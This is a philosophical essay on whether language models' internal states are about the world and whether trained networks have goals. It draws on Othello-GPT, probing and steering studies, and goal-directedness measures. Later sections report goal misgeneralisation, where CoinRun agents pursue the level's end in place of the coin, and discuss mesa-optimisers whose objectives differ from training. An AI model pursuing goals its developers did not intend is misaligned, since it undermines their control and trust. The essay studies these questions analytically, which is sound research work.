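An older thought experiment, from Bender and Koller in 2020, makes the conclusion attractive. They imagined a superintelligent octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two castaways, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers one of the castaways itself. It may produce sensible replies about coconuts, but it has never come across a coconut and has nothing to connect the signal for "coconut" with.

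Some philosophers accept a conclusion of this kind. Butlin, in *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021), argues that language models cannot understand human languages because they perform only linguistic tasks, which limits what they can represent. Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, applies Millikan's theory to the vectors that an algorithm learns for individual words, and concludes that these vectors describe the contexts in which words appear. That seems right for vectors whose only function is to help predict neighbouring words, though a large model processes its vectors much further before it predicts anything.

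Each premise is open to question. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, offers conditions for representation that do not mention selection. A state R represents a feature z if R carries information about z, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to z, and R plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman also objects to tying representation to success, because a map of Toronto is still a map of Toronto even if someone always holds it upside down and reliably gets lost. A state that carries information about Paris usually also carries information about the word "Paris", and Yetman leaves open whether models represent the world or only features of text. The conditions therefore remove the argument's first premise without establishing the opposite conclusion.

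The second premise assumes that training is the only source of functions. If functions come from deployment, a company that uses a model to answer questions about geography gives the model's parts functions that pre-training did not.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, accept the argument's framework but reject its conclusion. They think a state refers to something in the world if it has a suitable causal and informational relation to that thing and a suitable history of selection. Text can supply the relation, because the people who write it see coconuts and write about them. The chain is indirect, as it is between most people and quarks or ancient cities. But Williams points out that people often write about things that are absent, imaginary or still to come, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that there is a coconut nearby. Even if the chain is good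 enough, the state still needs the right history, which is the subject of the third premise.

### What a part can contribute to prediction

Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and hearts are for pumping because pumping helps animals do that. If a part's function had to match the standard for selecting the whole, every organ would be for reproduction and the frog's visual states would all be about tadpoles. In the same way, a state inside a language model might lower prediction error by tracking something that is not a token, and training would then have selected it for tracking that thing. The third premise can therefore be true of the whole model while the conclusion is false of its parts.

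In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein also treat representing the world as a possible means to a model's training objective, and hold that training meets the teleosemantic requirement for selection. Among their evidence is work by Shai and colleagues (2024), who trained transformers only on the outputs of *hidden Markov models*, processes that pass through hidden states, each of which makes some outputs more likely than others. The transformers' activations nevertheless came to carry estimates of how probable each hidden state was, arranged in the geometry that the theory of such processes predicts. The estimates also contained information about outputs beyond the next one.

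Even if a state could help by tracking the world, we still need evidence that it does. Williams discusses a finding by Abdou and colleagues (2021), who compared language models' activations for colour words with a standard map of how similar colours look. The two matched to a modest but significant degree. The models might be using the similarity of turquoise to blue, or the fact that people write the two words in similar contexts. In the second case, the match with colours would be a side effect of a match between colours and the way people write about them.

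Williams therefore requires of any such match that later processing be sensitive to the relations in question, and that the model's success depend on how well those relations match the thing in the world. A frog's brain activity might by chance match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but this would not help explain how the frog catches flies.

Merullo and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence of the first kind. They found that adding the same vector at certain layers turned the names of countries into the names of their capitals, such as "Poland" into "Warsaw", "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. The vector affects the output, but it might correspond to the political relation between a country and its capital or to writers' habit of mentioning the two together.

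A model's activations may match both countries' real capitals and the country-city pairs that often occur together in text. Williams proposes separating these two matches by changing one at a time. The two can differ for countries such as Australia, which writers may well mention with Sydney more often than with Canberra. An experimenter could adjust the activations to fit the real capitals more closely, then adjust them to fit the pairs in text, and see which change helps the model more. For a model that has only had pre-training, "helps" has to mean that it gives higher probabilities to the tokens that people write.

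A 2023 experiment by Chen, Gan and colleagues (a different group from the one that studied syntactic attention) comes close. They found directions in two language models that corresponded to latitude and longitude. When they pushed the activations for a city away from its true coordinates, the models got much worse at naming the country it was in. Pushing them towards the true coordinates helped only slightly. Williams has reservations because the experimenters scored the models' answers by whether they were true, although nobody had trained these models for truth, and because they did not try the rival adjustment based on which words occur together.

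A model could also use facts to produce a false answer. Williams imagines a model continuing a text by somebody who is bad at geography. It might start from the real capital and then move its answer away from it, because a wrong answer is more likely in that text. The state that carries information about the real capital would then have the function of tracking the world, even though it helps produce a false answer.

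### What fine-tuning changes

Companies usually give a chatbot further training, called *fine-tuning*, in which people compare its answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and those predictions serve as a reward. Williams argues that pre-training and fine-tuning stabilise different things, and illustrates this by imagining that Poland moves its capital to Kraków. At first hardly anyone hears of the move, and people keep writing that the capital is Warsaw. A model that answers "Warsaw" still succeeds if its task is to produce likely text, but now fails if its task is to answer questions about capitals.

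The difference already appears in the slopes that training follows. Suppose that text completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney" 60 per cent of the time and "Canberra" 40 per cent (again invented numbers), and let p be the probability that a model gives to "Canberra". If the logit of "Canberra" rises slightly relative to that of "Sydney", the average pre-training loss changes at the rate

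p − 0.4

which is zero when p matches the text. Now suppose that fine-tuning gives a reward of 1 for "Canberra" and 0 for "Sydney". The average reward is p, and it rises at the rate

p(1 − p) = 0.24 when p = 0.4

Fine-tuning keeps strengthening whatever makes the model favour the true answer, even where pre-training would leave the model unchanged. Coelho Mollo and Millière base their most confident argument on this. In their 2026 post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they say that states that help a model give true answers persist through fine-tuning because they carry information that matters to success, and success now depends on how the world is.

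A state formed during pre-training may survive fine-tuning because it leads to reward, or because nothing in fine-tuning disturbed it. To show that fine-tuning gave a state its content, researchers would need evidence that the reward strengthened the state, or that the state would have faded without it.

The reward also depends on what raters believe. If they think that Sydney is the capital, the slope in the example becomes −0.24 and training pushes the other way. One could conclude that fine-tuning selects for what raters approve of, just as evolution could be said to have selected for snapping at small dark things. Williams can answer that raters approve of an answer partly because it is true, so truth is one of the causes of the model's later behaviour. In pre-training, a sentence's falsity matters only if it makes the sentence rarer. The two stages do differ in this way, but the difference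 gives no reason to think that the model's states track the facts on questions that raters usually get wrong.

### Words that already have meanings

A model's outputs might be about the world even if its internal states were not. The word "Warsaw" named a city long before anyone trained a model to print it. In 2024 the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod argued that we should apply theories of *linguistic* meaning to a model's outputs. He used Gareth Evans's account of how communities use names and Millikan's account of how words get their functions. On his view, even if a model has no states that meet the conditions for thought, it doesn't follow that its outputs are meaningless.

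Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) disagree with Grindrod in *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*. They hold that words have literal meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions, that language models cannot plausibly have these intentions, and that deferring to human usage cannot replace them. The intentions of people who write and read English seem enough to give "Warsaw" a meaning in English. They and Grindrod disagree about whether each new use of the word also requires its own intention, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye need a further argument that it does.

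Butlin's position partly resembles Grindrod's, but it concerns concepts as well as words. He distinguishes language models from chatbots, which use language with people. According to *social externalism*, what a person's concept refers to can depend on their language community, even if they understand the subject badly. For example, many people can think about arthritis without knowing that it affects only joints. Butlin argues that chatbots could share human concepts in this way. He treats their lack of perception as one more kind of incomplete understanding.

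Neither proposal covers what a particular direction in a network's activations is about. An output such as "Warsaw" can inherit a meaning from English because it is an English word. No community of speakers has used a direction in activation space as a word, so its content has to come from somewhere else.

### The board in Othello-GPT

These positions are easiest to compare on a model trained on a very narrow domain. Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. In 2023 Li and colleagues trained *Othello-GPT*, a transformer with 25 million weights, on lists of moves such as F5 D6 C3, with no rules or description of the board. One training set came from a computer that played random legal moves.

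Keeping track of the board lowers a model's loss on lists of Othello moves. After Black opens with F5, White has three legal replies: D6, F4 and F6. If White picks one at random, the lowest average loss any model can reach on this move is ln 3, or 1.10. A model that tracked only which 59 squares were empty could not get below ln 59, or 4.08. There are far too many possible games for the model to memorise them all.

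To find out whether the model tracked the board, Li and colleagues trained 64 probes, one for each square. Each was a small non-linear network that classified its square as black, white or blank from the model's activations. Their error rate was as low as 1.7 per cent, compared with more than 20 per cent for linear probes and about 25 per cent for non-linear probes on an untrained network.

A probe with a low error rate might itself be computing the board from a record of the moves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this worry about the non-linear probes. Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations until the probe gave a different board, and checked what the model predicted next. After the opening F5, for example, the disc on E4 is black. If it were white, F4 would no longer be legal for White, but C6, E6 and G6 would be. No real game could reach that position, because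 Black's first move always leaves White with a single disc. After such edits, including ones that produced impossible boards, the model's predictions tended to fit the edited board. Statistics about past games could hardly have supplied the right answers for positions that never occur.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg later found, also in 2023, that linear probes work well after all if the labels are "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". The reason is simple arithmetic. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for one that belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. A disc's colour, with black as +1, is then

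colour = m × t

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of activations, with fixed weights. If the activations encode m linearly, the probe can recover m but not its product with t. The "mine" and "yours" code suits the model's task because the rules, stated in these terms, are the same for both players. Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that the contents of a network's states may not match the concepts people would have used, and this code is a mild example. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), later work found linear board codes even in transformers with one layer and one attention head.

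As Goldstein and Levinstein note, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that the network's predictions depend partly on a collection of local rules alongside a model of the board. One such rule might be that F4 is legal if E4 is "yours" and D4 is "mine". Rules like this are compatible with a board state if they take it as input, since they are then using it. Rules that went directly from recent moves to a prediction would bypass the board state, and the more the network relied on them, the less the board state would explain.

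There are also doubts about how much the researchers' labels contributed. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that sparse autoencoders partly answer these doubts, because researchers do not specify in advance which features the autoencoders should find. But in 2024 a researcher who writes as Robert_AIZI reported that sparse autoencoders had found only 9 of 180 board-state features in Othello-GPT. The editing experiments are better evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board state, since they do not depend on an unsupervised method finding it.

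*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the training with seven families of models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and looked for the board's layout in what the models had learned. It describes its results as more direct evidence that such models learn the board. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the earlier experiments, calling the network's model of the board accurate but imperfect.

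The model has a state that encodes the position of the discs, and later layers use it. This doesn't settle whether the state is *about* the discs, since the computer-generated games involved no actual discs and the position follows entirely from the list of moves. Whenever E4 has a white disc, the list is also one that leaves E4 white, so the state could be about the list instead.

The two differ when the record contains a mistake. Suppose a model learns from records of games played with real discs, and one record lists E6 where Black played F5. The model's state marks E6 as occupied, but that square is empty on the real board. None of the philosophers discusses this case, but their positions suggest the following answers.

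| Position | What the state is for | After the typing mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token argument | Summarising the moves on the list | It is correct, because the list contains E6 |
| Butlin | Helping with a task that consists only of handling symbols | It cannot be wrong about discs, because it does not represent them |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Tracking the board, because that helped to predict moves (a tentative claim) | It misrepresents the board |
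| Goldstein and Levinstein | Representing the position | It is wrong if "the position" means the one on the table |
| Williams | Matching whichever structure explains the model's success | The answer depends on which structure that is |
| Grindrod | The theory covers outputs, not internal states | "E6" still names a square, whatever the state is about |

The typing mistake gives some support to the view that the state is about the board rather than the list. The players' later moves depend on the discs in front of them, so after the mistake a state that follows the list will lead to worse predictions. The state lowered the loss in training because the lists were usually accurate, just as snapping at small dark things fed frogs because those things were usually flies. Anyone who thinks the frog's state means "fly" therefore has the same reason to say that this state means "disc". A follower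 of Neander can still say that the network is responding properly to the symbols it received.

For the model that learned from random games, there is no longer a case that its internal states are about discs, but there is still a case that they are about the board position. Nobody can define the position without the rules of the game, and it is not a token or a frequency of tokens. A defender of the next-token argument could still call it a property of text, and Goldstein and Levinstein compare the rules of Othello to a grammar that allows some moves and forbids others. But training only on next-token prediction selected a state for tracking the position, so we can't infer what a model's parts are about from what training selects in the whole model. This gives much less support to the idea that a model trained on ordinary text has states about coconuts, because no exact rules connect the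 words to the things.

### Where the first representations come from

Even if training can settle which content a state has, it may not explain how a network comes to have any states with content. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that teleosemantics cannot explain this without assuming part of what it has to explain. Teleosemantics holds that a state represents something only if selection favoured it for the way the rest of the system uses it. Wu accepts that selection involves no representation, but sees a problem with the use. If other parts of the system already use the state as a guide to flies, for example, the system already has the kind of organisation whose first appearance needs explaining. Wu does not count this against teleosemantics as an account of what an existing representation means, and raises the same objection to several rival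 theories.

Researchers could watch this organisation appear in Othello-GPT during training. At the start, the weights are random and no layer works out legal moves. An activation might correlate weakly with who owns the disc on E4. As the loss falls, that activation and the later weights that use it could strengthen each other, as previous-token heads and induction heads probably do. This describes the process using activations, weights and a falling loss, without referring to content.

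A defender of teleosemantics can therefore reply that selection requires only causal use, which researchers detect by patching. The state acquires content because this use helped, so the use did not have to be a response to content at first.

Wu, however, asks for more than causal use. For a state to be what Wu calls a *content-manipulable representation*, later operations must be sensitive to what the state is about, and a mismatch must count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not just to an observer. The training loss measures Othello-GPT's errors, but after training nothing in the network responds when it predicts an illegal move. People who ask less of a representation can accept the reply and go on arguing about discs and lists, but those who accept Wu's standard have to say when causal use becomes sensitivity to content. There is no obvious place to draw that line, because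 training changes every weight a little at a time.

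## Whether a network has goals of its own

Othello-GPT tracks the board, but a version trained on random legal moves is not trying to win, because its training doesn't favour winning moves over losing ones. Parts of a system can have functions even if the system has no goal. For example, every part of a washing machine has a function, but the machine is not trying to clean clothes.

The whole system can also have a function without having a goal of its own. A bank's chatbot, for example, has the deployment function of answering questions. A purposive reading adds the claim that the network would select different outputs if its usual ones stopped serving its goal. Philosophers disagree about what would make this claim true, and some think it can be worth making even if it is not true.

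### Three ways to read "it is trying to win"

Daniel Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use its material and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it works as intended, so an alarm clock will ring at the time its owner set. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. People who play chess against a computer take this stance because they can't calculate what the electronics will do. They assume that the program will notice the threat to its rook and move it.

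For Dennett, if this strategy reliably predicts a system's behaviour, the system really does have beliefs and desires, because there is nothing more to having them. His defence of real patterns supports this, since a prediction in terms of goals can briefly describe a great deal of behaviour. In the 1970s a chess programmer told him about a rival's program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. The program contained many explicit representations, but none meant anything like "get the queen out early". The tendency came from other rules. For example, a rule that gives points for every square a player's pieces attack might be enough to produce it, because the queen attacks the most squares.

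A realist about goals holds that a system has a goal only if some internal state represents the goal and helps select the means to it. Successfully predicting the system's behavior by attributing a goal to it is not enough. On this view, the remark about the queen is convenient but strictly false. The program may still have other goals. If it generates possible moves, scores the resulting positions and plays the move with the highest score, it has something like the goal of reaching high-scoring positions.

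Immanuel Kant offered a different option in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). He thought that people cannot study a living thing without supposing that its parts are there for the sake of the whole, but that this supposition only guides the investigator and gives no knowledge of the thing itself. An anatomist who assumes that every part of the eye helps the animal to see will ask what the lens contributes, then answer by ordinary causal research. Similarly, a researcher might assume that a chess network is trying to win and look for activations that respond to threats, without ever asserting that the network has a goal.

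Kant and Dennett both justify talk of purposes partly by its usefulness. Dennett holds that if attributing a purpose to something is successful, the attribution is true, while Kant leaves its truth open however often it helps. Engineers want to know whether a network will pursue the same end in untested circumstances, but they can't predict this from Kant's principle, which is a rule about how to investigate.

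The usual objection to the intentional stance is that it applies to almost anything, even a lectern, whose behavior one can predict perfectly by supposing that it wants to stay where it is. Dennett replies that this adds no predictive power. Thermostats are harder to dismiss this way, because "it wants the room to be at 20 degrees" does help someone who doesn't know how a thermostat works. A reader's comment on the forum post *The Intentional Stance LLMs Edition* argues that people use one stance for thermostats and another for humans. Nobody who says that a thermostat wants a warm room expects it to plan ahead. The word "wants" is therefore little help in prediction until the speaker specifies which human abilities it implies. Saying that a language model is trying to persuade someone is similarly unclear. It might imply that the model will change its argument if the first one fails, or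 only that its text resembles persuasive writing.

### Purposes that come from self-maintenance

Kant compared a watch with a tree. In the watch, one wheel moves another, but no wheel produces another, and the watch does not repair itself. The tree grows leaves, and the leaves keep the tree alive. Kant thought that only things like the tree call for judgments about natural purposes, and that a watch's purpose comes from the watchmaker.

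*Organisational accounts* of function keep this description of living things but drop Kant's reservation that purposiveness is only a rule for inquiry. In a well-known version that Mossio, Saborido and Moreno gave in 2009, a part has a function, roughly, if it helps to maintain an organised system that in turn produces and maintains the part. The heart keeps the blood moving, and the body that the blood supplies keeps the heart alive. The system also needs several parts that make different contributions, which excludes a candle flame, even though its heat keeps melting the wax that feeds it. On these accounts, an organism's purpose is to go on existing, and its parts can be judged to fail by that standard. Having purposes does not depend on having ancestors, so a living creature made by lightning could have them as soon as it began to maintain itself.

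A trained network does not maintain itself in this way. Engineers store and copy its weights, and other people power and repair the machines it runs on. If an attention head stops copying tokens, the fault does not endanger the head. On an organisational account, the network therefore has no purpose of its own, even if it plays chess well. Training with weight decay comes a little closer to self-maintenance, since a weight then lasts only if it affects the predictions. But the network does not produce or maintain the training program.

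Someone who thinks a network has purposes of its own could point out that people keep a model running because it is useful, so its outputs contribute to its survival. The same is true of wheat, which farmers sow because they can sell it, but a wheat plant also builds its own leaves. A network would be more like the plant if it earned money, rented its own servers and repaired damaged copies of its weights.

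Even then, it would not follow that the network was trying to win at chess. People can also have goals that conflict with maintaining themselves, as someone on a hunger strike does. Organisational accounts give a reason to deny that anything is good or bad for a network that does not maintain itself. But a purposive reading claims that the network selects means to an end, and these accounts give little reason to expect otherwise.

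### Scoring goal-directedness

Dennett did not say how successful a prediction has to be. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns his idea into a number, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). MEG measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a grid, with cheese to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse chooses a direction. The supposed goal takes the form of a utility function U, which is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. A mouse with this goal may still make mistakes, so the measure considers every level of competence. For each average utility that a mouse could achieve, it takes the most random way of choosing that achieves exactly that average. This avoids building in any further assumptions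 about the mouse. For a single choice, the result is a family of policies

π_β(d | s) = exp(β E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β E[U | d′, s]), summed over the options d′

where s is the situation, d is the choice and β is the level of competence. At β = 0 the mouse chooses at random. As β rises, it gets the cheese more and more reliably, and at negative values it tends to avoid the cheese. The score of the policy π that the mouse actually follows is

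MEG_U(π) = max over β of the average under π of Σ [log π_β(D | s) − log(1/n)]

where the sum runs over the mouse's decisions D and n is the number of options in each. The first logarithm measures how well the best-fitting member of the family predicts what the mouse does, and the second measures how well a random guess predicts it.

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting β makes that probability 0.8:

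e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)) = 0.8, so β = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. For a random guess it is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse therefore scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options.

Doubling all the utilities does not change the score, because the best-fitting β halves. The score is zero for any outcome that the system's decisions cannot affect. Both results are desirable, since the units of utility are arbitrary and nobody can pursue an end through actions that don't influence it.

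Reaching a goal is weaker evidence that an agent is pursuing it when the goal is easy to reach. MacDermott and colleagues tested agents that cross a small grid beside a cliff, and enlarged the goal region from one square to four along each edge. The best policy's goal-directedness score for reaching that region fell, because more of the possible policies now did well. But the score stayed high when it was calculated with whichever utility function fitted best. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour fitted the narrower goal of reaching just those squares, even though it had not been rewarded for preferring them.

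A high score does not show whether the system favours the outcome. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, although MacDermott and colleagues note that a change of sign could correct this. The choice of outcome matters more, because any system that always responds to the same situation in the same way gets the maximum score if the outcome is its own actions. One can always invent a utility function that rewards exactly those actions. They conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would not be very informative.

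It is also hard to separate means from ends with this measure. Suppose a mouse can affect whether it gets cheese only by pressing a lever. MacDermott and colleagues prove that, in cases like this, the score for the lever is at least as high as the score for the cheese. So one could not conclude from the scores alone that the mouse presses the lever to get the cheese.

The score does not depend on what produces the behaviour. A machine with the two rules "if the cheese is on the left, go left" and "if the cheese is on the right, go right" scores 0.69. Dennett might accept that it wants cheese in some minimal sense, but a realist would not, because nothing in the machine represents getting the cheese. The measure also covers only the situations in which researchers observe the system, and a goal that predicts behaviour well in those situations may predict it poorly in others.

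### An agent that runs past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a network's goal can differ from its training objective. If engineers reward a network for collecting coins, it may become very good at collecting them without having that as its goal.

The experiment used *reinforcement learning*, in which a network (here called an agent) acts in an environment and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the level and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. A program generated many different levels, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a series of button presses.

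The trained agent reached the coin reliably. When Langosco and colleagues tested it on levels where the coin was in a random place, it still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, which they distinguish from cases where an agent in a new environment stops doing anything sensible.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. In another version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. That small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level it never stopped jumping against the right-hand wall, although the coin was visible behind it.

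In training, the coin and the right-hand end of the level both went with reward, just as stripes and grass both went with zebras in the pictures. Separating the coin from the right-hand end even slightly in training makes a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often in the tests. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough to produce agents that could find coins anywhere.

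The original agent's goal is harder to identify. It could have been moving right or looking for the end wall. The training method gives the network a second output, the *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow and guides changes to the part that chooses actions. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images and found that they were much higher at the end of a level, while a visible coin made no discernible difference. They then built levels whose end wall the agent could pass through. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent seeking the highest estimate should have stayed there. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going right.

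The reward was for coins, the critic assigned high value to the wall, and the agent's actions fitted a tendency to move right. None of these can simply be called the agent's real goal, although only the last predicts what it does in the altered levels. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) report evidence that the internal state of such an agent does not represent the coin at all. If they are right, a realist has to say that the agent was never trying to get the coin, even during training, when it got the coin almost every time. For someone who takes the intentional stance, "it wants the coin" and "it wants to reach the right-hand end" predicted the agent's behavior equally well until the coin moved.

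Agents in other games also picked up goals that nobody intended. One had learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. Another was rewarded for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It had trained where keys were scarce, and when keys were plentiful it went out of its way to collect far more than it could use. This could naturally be described as a means becoming an end, but the agent might equally have only ever learned to approach keys.

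### Systems that training optimises and systems that optimise

The inference from "training selected this network for getting coins" to "this network is trying to get coins" has a second weakness. Even if the coin had never moved, the network might not have had any goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) distinguishes being optimised from being an optimiser. People optimised the shape of a bottle cap to keep water in the bottle, but the cap does not look for ways to do so.

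Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent searches for weights that give a low loss, but the network it produces may not search for anything. They call a network that does search a *mesa-optimiser*, and its objective can differ from the training objective. A CoinRun agent could do well without any search, by always moving right and jumping when something is in the way. Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

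One method compares the hypothesis that a system is an agent with the hypothesis that it is a device. For some simple grids, it calculates how probable a series of moves would be if the system were pursuing one of many possible goals, and how probable if the system were following a fixed policy with no goal. A system that reliably went to where the goal used to be received a probability of 0.9999 of being an agent. One that got stuck when its starting point changed received only 0.07. This is a sensible way to separate competent errors from incompetent ones, but like MEG it uses behaviour alone, so it cannot show that a system searches.

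### Planned rhymes and planned routes

A person who writes a rhyming couplet usually thinks of the last word before finishing the line. A language model produces one token at a time, so it might improvise until it needs a rhyme. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes such couplets. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

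Researchers looked for features in a language model's activations, as others do with sparse autoencoders, and found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line of a rhyming couplet, before the model began the second. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature at that point, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that made sense and ended in "green" but did not rhyme.

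These interventions are better evidence than the early activity alone. A probe might find "rabbit" at the end of the first line just because carrots suggest rabbits. But the interventions also changed the words in between so that they led up to the new ending, as one would expect if the state for the last word helped select the words before it. Fitting earlier words to a later one is a modest case of choosing means to an end.

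The puzzle game Sokoban requires a longer chain of steps toward a goal. The player pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them, so one careless push can make the level impossible. Bush and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned Sokoban by reinforcement learning, without being given a model of the game or a search procedure. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would later step onto it and the direction in which it would later push a box off it. Plotted together on the board, the probes' outputs look like a route.

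To test whether the network used these routes, Bush and colleagues altered the activations so that the probes decoded a different route. This could make the agent take a longer path than it otherwise would have. They also found that the plans developed within the network in a way that closely resembled a search running forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. The plans appeared at about the same stage of training as the agent's ability to solve more levels when given extra time before moving.

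Taufeeque and colleagues had found something similar in 2024 in a network of the same design. In complicated positions, it sometimes walked in circles before starting on the puzzle, which gave it extra steps of computation. This brings no box closer to a target, so it is hard to explain as a direct response to the layout. It could still be a habit that training reinforced because it happened to give the network more time.

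Chess networks provide another case, closer to Dennett's. Jenner and colleagues (2024) examined the network in the chess engine Leela without the search program that normally accompanies it. In positions with a single best line of play, a simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy. Changing the activations on the squares of these future moves affected the network's choice of move unusually strongly. Unlike the program in Dennett's example, in which the programmer could find nothing about getting the queen out early, this network contains states that represent later moves and affect the present one.

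### States that resemble intentions

A plan is not yet an intention. Williams discusses the difference in *Intention-like representations in language models?*, which according to its abstract on PhilPeople reaches a mixed verdict. In *Iwan Williams*, an episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, he explains it through five marks of human intentions:

- They direct action. A belief that there is beer in the fridge should fit the fridge, while an intention to put beer there should change the fridge.
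- They can concern the next second or the next decade.
- They can be as detailed as a dance step or as vague as getting a well-paid job.
- They commit the person to one option, and people do not usually reconsider them without a reason.
- They shape further plans, by requiring suitable means and ruling out incompatible ends.

Williams applies these to the planned rhymes and to *function vectors*, the states that encode the task illustrated by a prompt's examples. After "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", a model will answer "down". If researchers take the vector for this task and insert it while the model processes the single word "common", the model will produce "rare". The vector is fairly abstract because it directs the model towards a kind of output without specifying a particular word. The planned rhymes do better on planning, since a general state for the rhyming sound activates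 suitable words, which then influence the rest of the line.

Commitment is the condition that both kinds of state meet least well. In the carrot example, states for several possible endings are active together, and all seem to influence what the model writes. The model then draws each token at random from its probabilities, so the same state can lead to different endings. Williams compares this with desires. A person can want several different holidays at once, but someone who *intends* to go to Denmark has stopped considering Thailand for the same week.

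A random choice can still become a commitment if the other options lose their influence afterwards. A person can toss a coin between Denmark and Thailand and then buy the ticket. Once the model has written "His hunger was like a starving", few endings other than "rabbit" make sense, so its own text may limit its later choices somewhat as a settled intention limits a person's. Researchers could check whether the state for "habit" fades at that point, and whether the model returns to "rabbit" after someone inserts a few words that lead elsewhere.

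Both kinds of state seem to have the causal role of directing output, but training may not have selected them for that role, because during pre-training a model only predicts text that already exists. On the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, Williams infers from this that some models may have states whose proper function is to direct behaviour, while in others the directing is a side effect of prediction. Later training on a model's own answers would favour the view that directing behaviour is the states' proper function. States that are active while a model is still reading a prompt may describe the prompt rather than direct anything, since the model produces no text at that stage.

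Other recent work also reaches no simple verdict. In the abstract of "Artificial Artists and their Intentions", Williams, Rajcic and colleagues claim that the kinds of intention an artist needs may already occur in some generative models. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have stable dispositions to act, as well as representations, and find the evidence inconclusive. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* (2026) argues that identifying a state as a belief, desire or intention by the role common sense gives each of them is too fragile a method without evidence from behaviour. The objection has some force against function vectors, because researchers have established their role mainly with short artificial prompts.

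### Telling a goal from a set of rules

All of this behaviour could in principle come from learned rules. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length. It would talk like an intelligent person, but it would only be looking up its replies. A network might similarly contain many rules that link situations to actions, and no state that represents a goal.

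Stored move sequences are not a realistic explanation for the stronger cases, because a puzzle that requires 20 choices among four directions has about a trillion possible sequences, far more than a small network could store. A network that did not consider alternatives would need general rules, such as "push a box along a clear row towards a target". Enough of these rules could solve many puzzles and might make it look as if the network had considered alternatives. However, a network that relies on such rules should respond differently to certain experiments than one that does consider alternatives.

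| Experiment | If general rules produce the behaviour | If a goal state selects the means |
|---|---|---|
| Block the usual route in a way that never occurred in training | The system may persist or get stuck | It takes another route if it can find one |
| Change only the state that stands for the end | Only outputs directly linked to that state change | The earlier steps change to suit the new end |
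| Change only what the system predicts an action will lead to | It acts as before | It drops the action if it no longer serves the end |
| Allow more time before acting | Little improvement | Improvement, mainly on problems that need many steps |
| Bring about the end whatever the system does | It acts as before | It no longer needs to act, if it can tell |

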